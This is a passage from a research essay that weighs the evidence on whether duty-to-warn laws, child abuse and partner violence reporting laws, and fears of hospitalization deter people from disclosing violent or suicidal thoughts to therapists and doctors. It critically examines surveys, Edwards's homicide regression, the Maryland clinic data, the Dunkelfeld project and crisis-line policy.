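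Many therapists also misunderstood the duty. Nearly 29% of those who answered thought it covered all threats, including ones the patient was unlikely to carry out. Nearly 15% overall, and 23% of psychologists, thought it covered threats of suicide, although a California court had ruled that it did not. A patient who asked one of these therapists about confidentiality could have been given good reason to hide suicidal thoughts that the *Tarasoff* duty did not cover.

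### What therapists thought their patients were doing

In the 1987 survey, 60% of therapists thought patients became at least somewhat more reluctant to talk once they knew the therapist might disclose something. Later writers quote this figure more than any other. It combines the 13.3% who answered "yes" with the 46.6% who answered "yes, somewhat". Another 39.9% answered "no".

Rosenhan and colleagues asked therapists whether patients seemed reluctant to divulge "certain information" once they learned that the therapist might discuss their case with a third party. The question did not mention violence, the police or *Tarasoff*, and a third party could be an insurer or a spouse. The researchers also didn't ask how many patients seemed reluctant, so a therapist who remembered one such patient in ten years could truthfully answer "yes". They acknowledge in a footnote that their study cannot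 determine whether patients were in fact reluctant.

*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011) reports that an earlier survey by Wise found that a quarter of therapists noticed greater reluctance to discuss violent thoughts. Wise's figure covers only violent thoughts, while the later 60% covers any information at all, so the two figures don't show that the problem more than doubled. The 25% is arguably more useful for judging a duty to warn, and it means that most therapists in Wise's survey did not report this change.

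Edwards, an economist, adds that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because the ruling exposed them to lawsuits. Even an honest therapist who already believes the law is ruining therapy will more readily blame the law for a patient's silence, when the patient may simply have been embarrassed.

Therapists can more easily notice that a patient has left than that a patient is withholding something. In the 1987 survey, 71.8% of therapists did not think that any patient had ever left because confidentiality might be broken. These answers don't fit well with the survey's conclusion that "many of these patients simply abandon treatment". They support the weaker claim that more than a quarter of therapists thought they had lost at least one patient this way during their careers.

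Rosenhan and colleagues also report that therapists who bring up disclosure when a patient makes a threat are more likely to feel they have lost patients than those who raise it routinely during therapy. This would favour early, routine explanation, but the figures are ambiguous. They are 26.3% for therapists who explain at the outset, 8.5% for those who do so later as a general practice, 15.1% for those who wait to be asked and 50.2% for those who wait for a threat. These add up to about 100%, so they may show how the therapists who felt they had lost patients were divided among the four habits, not how often therapists with each habit felt they had lost patients. If so, timing made little difference, because the figures for the whole sample are almost the same (26.5%, 12.8%, 16.6% and 51.4%). Even if the figures do compare rates of loss, therapists who discuss disclosure after a threat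 may simply see more patients who make threats, and such patients may leave for many reasons.

The survey suggests that few patients knew about the rule. Only 22.1% of therapists always told patients that something said in therapy might have to be disclosed. About half raised it after a patient had already threatened violence. Psychologists were much more likely than psychiatrists to explain the rule at the outset (43.3% against 12%). So in the 1980s, many Californians probably told their therapists about violent thoughts believing that nobody else would find out. Rosenhan and colleagues suspect that some therapists wanted to preserve that "illusion of confidentiality". Because many patients weren't warned in advance, the surveys can't show what would happen if every patient got a clear explanation before saying anything.

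Few patients would have learned about the duty from experience, either, and a patient in ordinary weekly therapy was unlikely to know anyone whose therapist had called the police. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* examined police and court records in San Francisco and found only 337 notifications in five years. Most came from public facilities such as psychiatric hospitals and crisis clinics rather than private practices. In *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim*, researchers interviewed 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco. Of these, 22 had issued a warning, mostly about patients in emergency rooms or on wards.

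### Did the laws increase homicides?

Griffin Edwards tried to avoid relying on therapists' impressions by looking at homicide rates, which should have risen if Clark was right about a net increase in violence. The analysis first appeared in the 2011 dissertation and later in a journal as *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014). The figures below are from the dissertation.

Edwards first sorted the states by their laws. Some states have a *mandatory* duty to act on a credible threat, others have a *discretionary* rule that only permits a therapist to break confidentiality, and the rest have no such law. States adopted their rules at different times, which makes a comparison possible. Colorado, for example, imposed a mandatory duty in 1987, while Kansas never passed a law.

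Edwards compared homicide in each state before and after its law, then compared that change with the change in other states over the same years. Comparing Colorado with Kansas in a single year would reveal little about the law's effect, because the two states differ in many other ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that homicides fell from 10 to 9.5 per 100,000 people in a state that adopted the duty and from 10 to 9 in one that did not. From these numbers, Edwards would attribute the gap to the law and conclude that it had raised homicides by about 5%, even though they fell in both states.

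In simplified form, the equation for each state and year is:

log(homicide rate) = α × mandatory duty + β × discretionary duty + controls + state effect + year effect + error

Each duty term equals 1 when that kind of law is in force and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect the whole country at once. The controls include unemployment, income, police spending, suicide rates, beer taxes and other crime. The main results also allow each state its own trend over time. Because the homicide rate is in logarithms, α is roughly the percentage change in that rate associated with a mandatory duty.

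Using death certificates from 1981 to 2003, Edwards estimated α at 0.058 when counting each law from the year it passed and 0.045 when counting from its first full year. These estimates are the source of the widely quoted 5%, which Edwards equates to 4.35 additional deaths a year per million people. They are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a plausible range of about 0 to 12% for the first and 1% to 9% for the second.

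Several checks support the finding. The duty applies to threats against people the patient can identify, so it should have less effect on killings of strangers. When Edwards excluded those killings, the estimated increase rose to between 10% and 13%. Laws made by judges and by legislatures had statistically similar effects. Edwards takes this as a sign that the laws were not a response to rising crime, since judges deciding a negligence case are not setting crime policy. Future laws did not predict present homicides, and the duty had no consistent relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery.

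Other results give the theory less support. In four states where courts had only hinted that they would impose a duty in the right case, killings by people other than strangers *fell* by about 16%. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, although four states is a small sample. Edwards also reports that the laws did not affect manslaughter, which involves no plan that a patient could reveal. But the coefficients printed for that test are almost identical to those for homicide, apparently because of a copying error, so readers cannot confirm the result. A second version of the test, which dates court-made laws from lower-court rulings, showed no clear effect on manslaughter.

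Edwards recommends that states move to a discretionary duty to warn, or to none, and expects fewer homicides if they do. The estimated effect of discretionary laws on homicides was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly a 10% fall to an 11% or 12% rise. The data are consistent with discretionary laws being as harmful as mandatory ones, or with discretionary laws saving lives.

### Objections to the 5% figure

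Psychiatric patients commit a small share of homicides, so their behaviour would have to change a great deal to affect the total much. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were the same and the law affected only those people, their killings would have to rise by half to raise all homicides by 5%. If only half of them had heard of the duty, killings by that half would have to double. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people who would have been in treatment but for the law. That is fair, but it requires a great many potential killers to have known about the rule and avoided treatment because of it, at a time when most Californian therapists did not routinely explain it even to their own patients. The 5% is also a net figure, so if some warnings saved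 lives, the law must have caused even more killings than the 5% implies.

State laws are difficult to classify. Edwards measures the effect of a duty from the point when a statute imposes it. But therapists' organisations often lobbied for these statutes because they wanted protection from open-ended lawsuits, as Rosenhan and colleagues describe in California. A law that spelled out when therapists were liable may have relieved those who already feared that a court would follow *Tarasoff*. Therapists in other states were also becoming more willing to warn before their states required it, so states without a duty were affected too. California's ruling contributes almost nothing to the estimate because it came in 1976 and the data begin in 1981.

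The timing of the laws is a more serious problem. By Edwards's count, sixteen states adopted a mandatory duty between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was spreading through American cities and driving up killings at different times in different places. The year effects remove only changes common to all states. Edwards controls for crack, but concedes that good national measures are scarce and has to use drug-related deaths for the years before 1993. If crack happened to reach some states at about the time they passed a duty-to-warn law, it may account for part of the 5%. The results for car theft and robbery make this less likely but don't rule it out.

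Even if the 5% figure is right, it doesn't show that patients kept quiet. Edwards lists several ways the laws could lead to killings: patients may hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and therapists may refuse to see such patients or prefer not to explore those thoughts. Edwards does not test which of these happened. Nearly half of the therapists in the 1987 survey admitted to avoiding dangerous patients, so this avoidance could account for a good part of any effect. The figure is weak evidence that the laws did harm, and weaker evidence that they did so by silencing patients.

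### Telling some people more than others

An experiment can isolate how patients respond by randomly choosing who hears a full explanation of the limits of confidentiality and who hears little or nothing. Neither crack cocaine nor the therapist's choice of patients can then explain a difference in what the two groups reveal.

Haut and Muehleman (1986), Taube and Elwork (1990) and Nowell and Spruill (1993) ran experiments of this kind with clients or volunteers. The results were mixed, with some comparisons showing no difference. In related work, the sociologist Eleanor Singer (1978) tested promises of confidentiality in social surveys. According to Rosenhan and colleagues, the promises made people slightly but measurably more willing to respond, and there were signs that the promises improved answers to sensitive questions.

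A null result in such an experiment can have more than one explanation. The extra detail may not matter to people, or both groups may have already assumed that a therapist would report a murder plan, so the explanation told them nothing new. Most participants also have no such plan, and a student who is asked about loneliness or drinking has little reason to change an answer after hearing when a therapist must warn a victim. The rule might matter a great deal to a man in Poddar's position, but an experiment would need a huge number of participants to include many like him, and people who avoid therapy because of the rule would never enrol.

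## What happens to disclosure when abuse must be reported?

Child abuse laws make far more conversations reportable than a duty to warn does, because they don't require a threat. US states generally require therapists to report whenever they have reasonable cause to suspect child abuse, often within 48 hours. According to *Child Abuse Reporting Laws* (Appelbaum, 1999), Americans filed about two million such reports a year in the 1990s. Some places have similar rules for adults whose partners beat them.

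The people involved in a report face different risks. A man who abuses a child faces prison. A woman whose partner beats her may be beaten again if the police visit him. A mother in family therapy may fear losing her children. Offenders seem to react most strongly, and at one clinic they stopped disclosing altogether. Victims of partner violence are divided about reporting, and most families already in therapy stay after a report.

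### Offenders at a Maryland clinic

The Johns Hopkins Sexual Disorders Clinic in Maryland treated adults who had sexually abused children. Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991), in *Effects of Statutes Requiring Psychiatrists to Report Suspected Sexual Abuse of Children*, counted disclosures there before and after two changes in state law. Maryland already required doctors to report abuse that they suspected when examining a child. In 1988 it extended the duty to abuse that adult patients admitted committing while in treatment. In 1989 it added abuse committed before treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned* (1991) gave the counts:

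| Change in the law | What the clinic counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988: abuse during treatment | Patients who disclosed such abuse | About 21 a year | 0 |
| 1989: abuse before treatment as well | Abusers who referred themselves | About 7 a year (73 in ten years) | 0 |

Chance is a poor explanation for these zeros. If self-referrals had kept arriving at random, at an average of 7.3 a year, a year with none would occur about once in 1,500 years.

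These patients' complete silence makes sense. They had regular contact with specialists who had every reason to tell them about the law. The law plainly covered what they would say, and disclosure could lead to prosecution. Californian therapy patients in the 1980s probably knew much less about the duty to warn.

Some of the missing patients may have taken another route to treatment. *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* (Peters, 1991) describes a memo in which a prominent Maryland psychiatrist warned patients and prospective patients about the new duty and suggested that people who had molested children see a lawyer first. The lawyer could then refer them to the clinic for an evaluation, and attorney-client privilege would protect what they disclosed. Anyone who reached the Hopkins clinic this way would not have counted as a self-referral, so the fall to zero may overstate how many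 people stayed away from treatment.

The study is also limited to one clinic and, because it was in print by April 1991, to at most about two years after the second change. Berlin, the clinic's leading psychiatrist, openly criticised the law, so the clinic may have warned patients about it more forcefully than others would, though this is no reason to doubt the counts.

The counts are weaker evidence of what happened to children. Before 1988, the clinic's therapists did not have to report the roughly 21 patients a year who admitted new abuse, so the authorities may never have heard about many of those cases. After the change, the therapists no longer heard about such cases either, so they lost the chance to respond, for example by persuading a patient to move out of a house where a child lived. The authorities gained no reports from these patients. Berlin argued that the laws therefore reduced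 the number of abused children who were identified.

### Confidential treatment in Germany

Germany has tried the opposite approach. In 2005, the Charité hospital in Berlin launched the Prevention Project Dunkelfeld for people who are sexually attracted to children and want help. *Dunkelfeld* means "dark field", the term for offences that never reach official records. People can join whether or not they have offended, as long as they are not under criminal investigation. The project identifies them by a code instead of a name.

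German therapists have no duty to report past abuse, and the criminal code protects their patients' confidentiality. A therapist may break confidentiality only when there is an acute danger of a serious crime. A patient can therefore safely tell his therapist that he abused a child last year, but he has less protection if he says he will abuse his niece tonight.

Many people have come forward on these terms. The project assessed 1,006 people between April 2005 and December 2016, or about 86 a year (Beier, Nentzl and colleagues, 2024, *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*). Of 56 men the researchers later followed up, nine had entered treatment shortly after abusing a child. A Maryland therapist would have had to report all nine. Teenagers in Germany also seek help. Westfal (2025), in *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld*, studied 117 minors who had used child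 sexual abuse material and found that 97% were unknown to the authorities.

Whether the treatment works is much less clear. The project's pilot study, *The German Dunkelfeld Project* (2015), compared 53 treated people with 22 on a waiting list. Attitudes that excuse abuse weakened in the treated group and did not change in the waiting-list group. But five of the 25 participants who had sexually abused children, and 29 of the 32 who had used abuse images, said they had continued during therapy. Mokros and Banse (2019) compared the changes in the two groups directly and found no significant difference.

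The later follow-up interviewed the 56 men an average of six years after treatment. Of those who had abused a child before, 7.7% had done so again. Among those who had used abuse images, 89.1% had gone back to them, though generally to less severe material.

König (2025), in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach*, objects that these figures rely entirely on what the men chose to report and omit more than half of those who completed treatment. Men who drop out of contact may be the most likely to reoffend. König also says the therapy could do harm, because intensive treatment has increased reoffending among low-risk offenders elsewhere.

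Replying in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the 'Dunkelfeld'*, Beier, von Heyden and colleagues (2025) argue that official records would miss nearly all of this offending, and that men who admit to so much of it are hardly low-risk. They also explain why some men were missing from the follow-up. Sixteen had finished treatment less than a year earlier, 39 had no valid contact details, 14 refused or withdrew, and one had died. Even with these explanations, the outcomes of 54 of the 110 eligible men are unknown. The follow-up also had no untreated comparison group over the same years, so it cannot show whether therapy reduced offending, increased it or made no difference. An outside evaluation that includes a randomised trial was due to run until June 2026, but the project's funding of €5 million a year was due to end six months earlier, according to a Bundestag document.

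This dispute is more about treatment than disclosure. By König's count, 48 of the 56 men told an interviewer that they had offended during the follow-up period, while only one said he was on probation for sexually abusing a child. Confidentiality produced admissions that the police would almost certainly not have obtained. It is less clear whether Dunkelfeld's therapists can do enough with such admissions to justify not passing them on. They can offer drugs that reduce sexual urges, which 16 of the 56 men received, and work with patients on keeping away from children, but most of the men who had used abuse images still went back to them.

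König also questions whether patients need anonymity as well as confidentiality. At a related clinic in Zurich, all patients voluntarily gave their names. Beier and colleagues reply that the Zurich clinic is unrepresentative and that Swiss helplines still offer anonymity at first contact. A person might reasonably want to stay anonymous until they have met the therapist and learned what the therapist will do.

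Some people stay silent even with a strong promise of confidentiality. In *Media Coverage of Pedophilia*, German therapists said that stigma kept some people from contacting them, and that others came but did not dare to say what was really going on inside them.

### Offenders who seek help despite a reporting law

Contrary to what the Maryland result would suggest, a Canadian treatment programme for potential abusers is growing even though every province has mandatory reporting. *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* (Stephens, McPhail and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme, Talking for Change, which offers therapy to adults who are attracted to children or worried that they may offend. It does not offer anonymity. Between August 2021 and September 2024, it received referrals for 162 people, 104 of whom had referred themselves. Monthly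 referrals rose from 2.4 in 2021 to 8.1 in 2024.

Staff explained the limits of confidentiality in a screening call. Of the 141 people who had this call, 108 went on to a full assessment. The programme turned away at least 18 of the other 33 because of their involvement with the law, so at most 15 people, or about one in ten, could have left because of what they heard about reporting. People who already feared a report may never have made contact.

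The people who came may also have held back. The Canadian and German studies both asked about past offences:

| | Talking for Change, Canada | Dunkelfeld, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists must report suspected child abuse | Yes | No |
| People in the detailed sample | 40 | 56 |
| Said they had sought or used abuse images | 27 (68%) | 45 (80%) |
| Said they had sexually abused a child | 4 (10%) | 26 (46%) |

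The two groups admitted to using abuse images at fairly similar rates, but the Germans were far more likely to admit to abusing a child. Seven of the Germans were already known to the justice system for child sexual abuse. Excluding them, the share of Germans who admitted to abusing a child is still about a third.

Canadian reporting law may explain part of this pattern. If a client says he has abused a child, the therapist has to consider a report. If he says he has looked at abuse images, there is usually no report, because the provinces that require professionals to report such images cover only images the professionals come across themselves. (AI companies' duty in the US likewise covers the material, not confessions about it.) The Canadians may therefore have talked freely about viewing images but kept quiet about abusing children. Stephens and colleagues treat the 10% as a conservative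 estimate for this reason.

Differences between the programmes could also explain it. Talking for Change aimed to reach people before they offended and excluded anyone with a sexual offence on record in the previous ten years. The German participants had completed about 14 months of therapy, so they had had longer to open up. The German figure for abuse also includes acts without physical contact, and the Canadian figure for images includes drawings and other fiction. The comparison is suggestive, but we can't use it to distinguish people who hid abuse from people who never committed it.

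The threat of a report can extend to people who have done nothing illegal. *Opening the Discussion on the Costs of Pedophilic Disorder* (2026) points out that child protection agencies may become involved if a clinician has reason to believe a child is at risk, even when the patient has not offended. Stephens and colleagues say that Canadian laws define "at risk" poorly. A father who is attracted to children but has never abused one cannot easily know in advance whether asking for help will bring a social worker to his home.

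Men who are violent towards their partners also fear the consequences of disclosure. *Healthcare experiences of perpetrators of domestic violence and abuse* (Calcia, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed six interview studies with 125 participants, all but one of them men. Barriers to telling a doctor or nurse included fear of the consequences, shame, and doubt that health services could help. Participants were more willing to talk when staff listened to them and offered practical support with the relationship. In a British study cited in the review, 16% of male patients disclosed negative behaviour in a relationship in a survey, but only 0.5% had any domestic violence, committed or suffered, in their medical records. Disclosure to doctors can evidently be very low even where doctors have discretion over reporting.

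### Victims of partner violence

A report to the police can endanger an abused woman even though she has committed no crime. In California, health workers must tell the police when they treat an injury that they know or suspect resulted from abuse, even if the patient objects. If she has no injury, reporting the abuse without her permission breaches her confidentiality. For example, emergency department staff must report that a woman's husband broke her wrist, but they need her permission to report that he threatened her with a knife.

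Kimberg, Vasquez and colleagues (2021), in *Fears of disclosure and misconceptions regarding domestic violence reporting amongst patients*, surveyed 528 patients at two emergency departments in San Francisco and Oakland. About 28% knew someone (possibly themselves) who had suffered domestic violence in the past year. Of these, 46% said the victim had been afraid to see a doctor. The most common fears were that the doctor would tell the police (31%) and that the abuser would find out (30%). Some victims also feared losing their children or being deported.

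Among respondents who knew a frightened victim, 54% said the person had gone to the doctor anyway and 39% said the person had not. These answers suggest that fear kept about 18% of all the victims from medical care. Fear of the police does not explain all of these cases, because some victims were afraid only of the abuser or were ashamed. Much of the information was second-hand, and Kimberg and colleagues could not check whether respondents had described the victims' reasons accurately.

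Only 35% of the patients understood the law. Another 28% thought that doctors always report domestic violence to the police, 11% thought that they never do, and 23% were unsure. The first mistake could deter an uninjured woman from disclosing abuse, even though the law would have protected her from a report. The second could lead an injured woman to confide in a doctor who then has to call the police.

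Undocumented immigrants had fewer mistaken fears than other patients, contrary to what the researchers expected. Only 9% of undocumented Latino patients thought doctors report undocumented victims to the immigration authorities, compared with 28% of patients who were legal residents and not Latino. One possible explanation is that people learn a rule more carefully when it could upend their lives. Both cities also had well-publicised policies that limited cooperation with immigration authorities, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

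For *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, Lippy and colleagues (2020) surveyed survivors recruited through the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. Many said they had avoided asking for help because they feared a report. Survivors whose disclosures had led to a report were more likely to say the report had made things worse than to say it had made them better. These answers are more relevant than the guesses of other patients, but people who contact a hotline may have had worse experiences than those who got effective help from a doctor or the police. The survey also relies on people's own explanations for their silence.

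The fear of police involvement is partly justified. Kimberg and colleagues cite an earlier hotline survey in which 80% of victims who had never called the police were afraid to, as were 66% of those who had called before. After dealing with the police, about a fifth felt safer, a third felt less safe and half felt no difference. Officers sometimes arrest the victim along with or instead of the abuser, and victims who speak little English are at greater risk.

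Yet in the California study, 67% of patients (68% of women and 66% of men) said that doctors should tell the police about domestic violence even when the victim does not want them to. Most of these patients were probably thinking about somebody else's situation, but some survivors agree with them. *Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence Injuries to the Police* (Rodríguez et al., 2001) found that recently abused women were less supportive of mandatory reporting than other women, though many still favoured it.

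Kimberg and colleagues describe a survey of women in a US health plan who thought that mandatory reporting would make it easier for victims to get help, but would also discourage them from telling a doctor and put them at greater risk of further abuse. Some victims may like mandatory reporting because they don't have to decide whether to involve the police. A woman who is too frightened to call them can tell her partner that the doctor had no choice.

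After attempts to change the reporting law failed, clinicians and police in San Francisco created an extra form that gives victims some control. A victim still cannot stop the report, but she can tell officers how to reduce the risks of responding to it, so she may have less to fear. She might ask them not to phone the house while her husband is home.

Doctors do not always follow these laws. Portugal made domestic violence a public crime in 2000, so prosecution can go ahead against the victim's wishes, and it requires health workers in public service to report cases. Moreira and Pinto da Costa (2024), in *Barriers and facilitators of the reporting by family doctors*, interviewed 54 family doctors there. Most agreed with mandatory reporting, but many gave reasons for not reporting. Some preferred to support a woman who was planning her own escape, because an early report could ruin the plan.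 One had asked her workplace's lawyers about a patient with visible injuries and was wrongly told that she could report only violence she had witnessed. Several feared losing their patients' trust, and one pointed out that the victim and the abuser may both be patients, so a family doctor may lose the trust of both. A patient who discloses abuse to one of these doctors therefore cannot know whether the doctor will report it.

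### Families in therapy after a report

Suppose a mother tells a family therapist that her husband hit their son with a belt. The therapist reports it, and a social worker visits. The mother might never come back, or she might decide the therapist was right.

Watson and Levine (1989), in *Psychotherapy and Mandated Reporting of Child Abuse*, examined therapy cases that involved reports. Steinberg, Levine and Doueck (1997), in *Effects of Legally Mandated Child-Abuse Reports on the Therapeutic Relationship*, surveyed psychotherapists. In both studies, some clients left therapy after the report, but most therapeutic relationships survived.

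Appelbaum expects the damage to be greatest when the patient is the abuser rather than the victim. That seems likely, because a report may protect an abused child but exposes the abuser to investigation. Short deadlines can add to the harm, because a therapist who has to report within 48 hours may not have another session before the deadline to explain the decision or invite the client to help make the report.

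These studies probably understate how much reporting deters disclosure, because they miss parents who stayed away and parents who came every week but never mentioned hitting their child. Clients who stay after a report may also talk less openly, or may stay mainly because leaving would look bad to a social worker.

Therapists also choose which cases to report, even when the law requires a report. Appelbaum cites a review of 12 studies in which an average of 40% of psychologists admitted failing to report at least one suspected case. They were less likely to report when they thought intervention would do more harm than good. If therapists hold back reports that they expect to destroy the relationship, a larger share of relationships will survive reporting than would under a strictly enforced law.

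Some critics of the laws would change what happens after a report. Appelbaum describes a Dutch system in which confidential investigators first offer the family treatment and support, and consider removing the child only if that fails or the parents refuse to cooperate. Virginia Weisz, a lawyer who taught clinicians about their duty to report, told the Los Angeles Times that therapists are not above the law, but that the authorities should give an abuser credit for being in treatment. Both ideas would give people less reason to fear a report while still letting the authorities know about the child.

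Others would limit which disclosures therapists have to report. Appelbaum suggests requiring reports only for serious harm, or letting therapists who treat abusers decide whether to report. In 1991 he had questioned the purpose of reporting abuse from years ago when the children had since grown up or left home. Discretion would help a patient who no longer has contact with children, but it would also leave children's safety to the judgment of a therapist who has heard only the abuser's account.

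### How identified cases can rise while disclosure falls

Reporting laws can also help authorities identify more abuse. In 2009, Western Australia began to require doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. Mathews and colleagues (2016) examined seven years of state records in *Impact of a New Mandatory Reporting Law on Reporting and Identification of Child Sexual Abuse* and found that the number of identified cases rose after the law took effect.

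This does not contradict the Maryland result, because most abuse does not come to light through an abuser's confession to a psychiatrist. A teacher may notice that a girl is frightened to go home, or a child may tell a nurse. A reporting law makes these professionals more alert and leaves them less room to stay silent. An invented example shows how this can outweigh a fall in disclosure:

| | Before the law | After the law |
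|---|---|---|
| Cases that someone discloses to a professional | 100 | 70 |
| Share of these that professionals report | 40% | 90% |
| Reports that come from disclosures | 40 | 63 |
| Other cases in which a professional notices signs | 200 | 250 |
| Share of these that professionals report | 25% | 60% |
| Reports that come from noticing signs | 50 | 150 |
| **Total reports** | **90** | **213** |

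In this example, the law deters 30 of the 100 people who would have disclosed abuse, yet the authorities learn of more than twice as many cases. Even the number of reports that come from disclosures rises, because professionals now report nearly everything they hear. When the reporting rate rises from 40% to 90%, disclosures have to fall by more than 56% before they produce fewer reports. At the Maryland clinic disclosures fell by 100%, so no increase in the reporting rate could make up for the loss.

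Many cases of abuse and neglect went unreported, so reports could rise substantially. Appelbaum cites an estimate that US child protection agencies investigated only 28% of cases of children harmed by abuse or neglect in 1993, partly because many of the other cases had never been reported. Peters cites a federal study in which 40% of 1,196 professionals admitted they had at some time failed to report abuse or neglect.

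A reporting law is also unlikely to deter young children from disclosing abuse. A seven-year-old who tells her teacher that her uncle abuses her has probably never heard of mandatory reporting, while the uncle may know that a psychiatrist would have to report him. The law can therefore lead to many reports based on children's disclosures but very few based on disclosures by abusers.

The Western Australian study counted only cases that reached the authorities, so it couldn't measure how many young people chose not to disclose abuse. A 15-year-old who knows that her teacher must report might say nothing because she doesn't want her father to go to prison, and the state's figures could rise even if many teenagers made that choice. The increase may also be partly due to the training and publicity that accompany a new law.

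## Do people hide suicidal thoughts for fear of police or hospital?

Some people say they do. Most therapy clients who explain why they hid suicidal thoughts say they feared the consequences, above all being hospitalized against their will. Surveys about crisis lines find about as much fear of the police. There is much less evidence on whether people disclose more without that fear, because researchers have mostly asked people for their reasons rather than changing the rules and counting disclosures.

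Unlike an abuser, a suicidal person has usually committed no crime, and mainly risks losing control over what happens next.

### How often people tell anyone

*Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (2024) reports that Hallford and colleagues (2023) pooled studies, mainly from the US and Europe, and estimated that fewer than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* (Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues, 2018) found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts in the Netherlands had told no one.

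In *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% of young people who had suicidal thoughts and were seeing a mental health professional had not told that professional. Disclosure looks more common among hospital patients. In *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024), 75% of 100 adolescent inpatients had disclosed their suicidal thoughts to somebody. But telling someone is one of the main ways teenagers come to be admitted to a psychiatric ward, so inpatient samples underrepresent those who told no one.

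Hallford and colleagues' estimates of disclosure were higher for relatives than for friends or professionals, though they could not compare the groups directly. The difference could reflect fear of what professionals can do, or that most people see their families more often than they see a psychologist.

### The reasons people give

The clearest evidence that people fear hospital comes from *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (Blanchard and Farber, 2020), which asked 66 therapy clients to explain briefly in writing why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalization, which clients expected even if they disclosed only mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were secondary reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were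 reduced or controlled.

All 66 clients had hidden their suicidal thoughts, so the study doesn't measure how many others were just as frightened but spoke anyway. Combining it with *Non-disclosing youth* gives a rough idea of scale. If 39% of suicidal clients say nothing, and nearly half of those would speak only if hospital were less of a threat, then a little under a fifth of all suicidal clients stay silent because of that threat. The true share could easily be lower, because the two studies covered different people and clients who say they would be more honest may not be.

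Fear of hospital or exposure is less prominent in other studies. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (2026) sorted TikTok posts by theme. In *Crisis line use and mental health care access among LGBTQ+ young people* (2025), Nath, Matthews and colleagues asked what had stopped Americans aged 13 to 24 from getting counselling they had wanted in the past year.

| Study | Who answered | Fear of consequences | Other reasons |
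|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and Farber | Clients who hid suicidal thoughts from a therapist | 70% feared practical consequences, chiefly hospital | Shame and embarrassment, less often |
| *Non-disclosing youth* | Young people with suicidal thoughts and a mental health professional | 25.9% doubted confidentiality | 15.8% had problems that interfered more with their lives; 15.6% expected the thoughts to pass |
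| *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* | People posting on TikTok | 34.4% of posts showed disclosure leading to punishment, mostly hospital | 31.1% concerned other people's feelings and impressions |
| Nath and colleagues | LGBTQ+ young people who wanted counselling but did not get it | 31% feared police or forced hospital care | 42% feared talking about it; 40% could not afford it; 37% needed a parent's permission |

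The 25.9% figure in *Non-disclosing youth* may be too low. It is the 133 people who doubted confidentiality as a share of all 513 respondents, including those who had told their professional. If only the people who had kept quiet answered the question about their reasons, about two thirds of them doubted confidentiality.

The shares differ partly because the researchers asked about withholding suicidal thoughts in different situations. Fear of hospital is most prominent among people who were already seeing a therapist and chose not to mention suicide. People who never reached a therapist may have met other obstacles first, such as the price or a parent. The worry is different again with friends and relatives, because a friend can't have anyone committed but can be burdened. Being a burden was the more common concern in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey.

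Researchers' choice of topic also affects what they find. *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief* (2025) reviewed studies of stigma and found that people kept quiet out of shame, embarrassment and fear of rejection. A review of studies on hospitalization would probably have found that fear of being hospitalized was the main reason.

### Patients who said no and then attempted suicide

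Nondisclosure matters most when it comes shortly before a suicide attempt. Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, searched the records of a health system in Washington State for patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a standard depression questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. They found 42 and interviewed 26.

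Many of these patients had told the truth. They were not thinking about suicide when they filled in the form, and some of their attempts were completely unplanned. Ten had been drinking at the time of the attempt. One man said he never spends days feeling suicidal, because he acts as soon as the feeling comes. No change to reporting rules would have led him to give a warning at an earlier visit.

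Other patients had lied or left things out, commonly because they feared what would follow. One imagined handcuffs and sirens, and did not know whether the therapist would call his wife. Another didn't want to lose privileges or be watched all the time. Patients also described embarrassment, trouble finding words, and doubt that anyone would help. One woman wanted her doctors to feel that their treatment was working. Richards and colleagues do not say how many patients gave each reason, so the interviews show that fear of losing control kept some people from disclosing suicidal thoughts before an attempt, but not whether it stopped more of them than embarrassment did.

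Ghosh and colleagues, who spoke to the student unsure what a university counsellor would have to report, don't give numbers either. Their 30 young adult participants described seven barriers that applied outside a crisis: fear of repercussions, burden, isolation, cost, cultural stigma, bad past experiences and wanting to seem strong. Some who feared the authorities or hospital were already seeing a professional. The researchers excluded anyone with a recent intense desire to die, so the people most likely to trigger a report did not take part.

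People can also disclose suicidal thoughts but hide how serious they are. In *I just held it to myself* (2026), a study of people who were suicidal during pregnancy or after giving birth, one participant told a therapist about having suicidal thoughts but left out the intent and the plan, which the therapist most needed to know. Researchers who only counted how many people disclosed suicidal thoughts would record this as a success. Another participant played down her thoughts of self-harm because she knew she would not kill herself and feared being committed anyway. Playing them down may have prevented a false positive.

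### What happens when a crisis line sends help

The possible consequences of disclosure are unusually concrete on crisis lines. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline connects Americans who call, text or message online to more than 200 local centres. Its safety policy allows "active rescue", which means sending emergency services without the person's consent.

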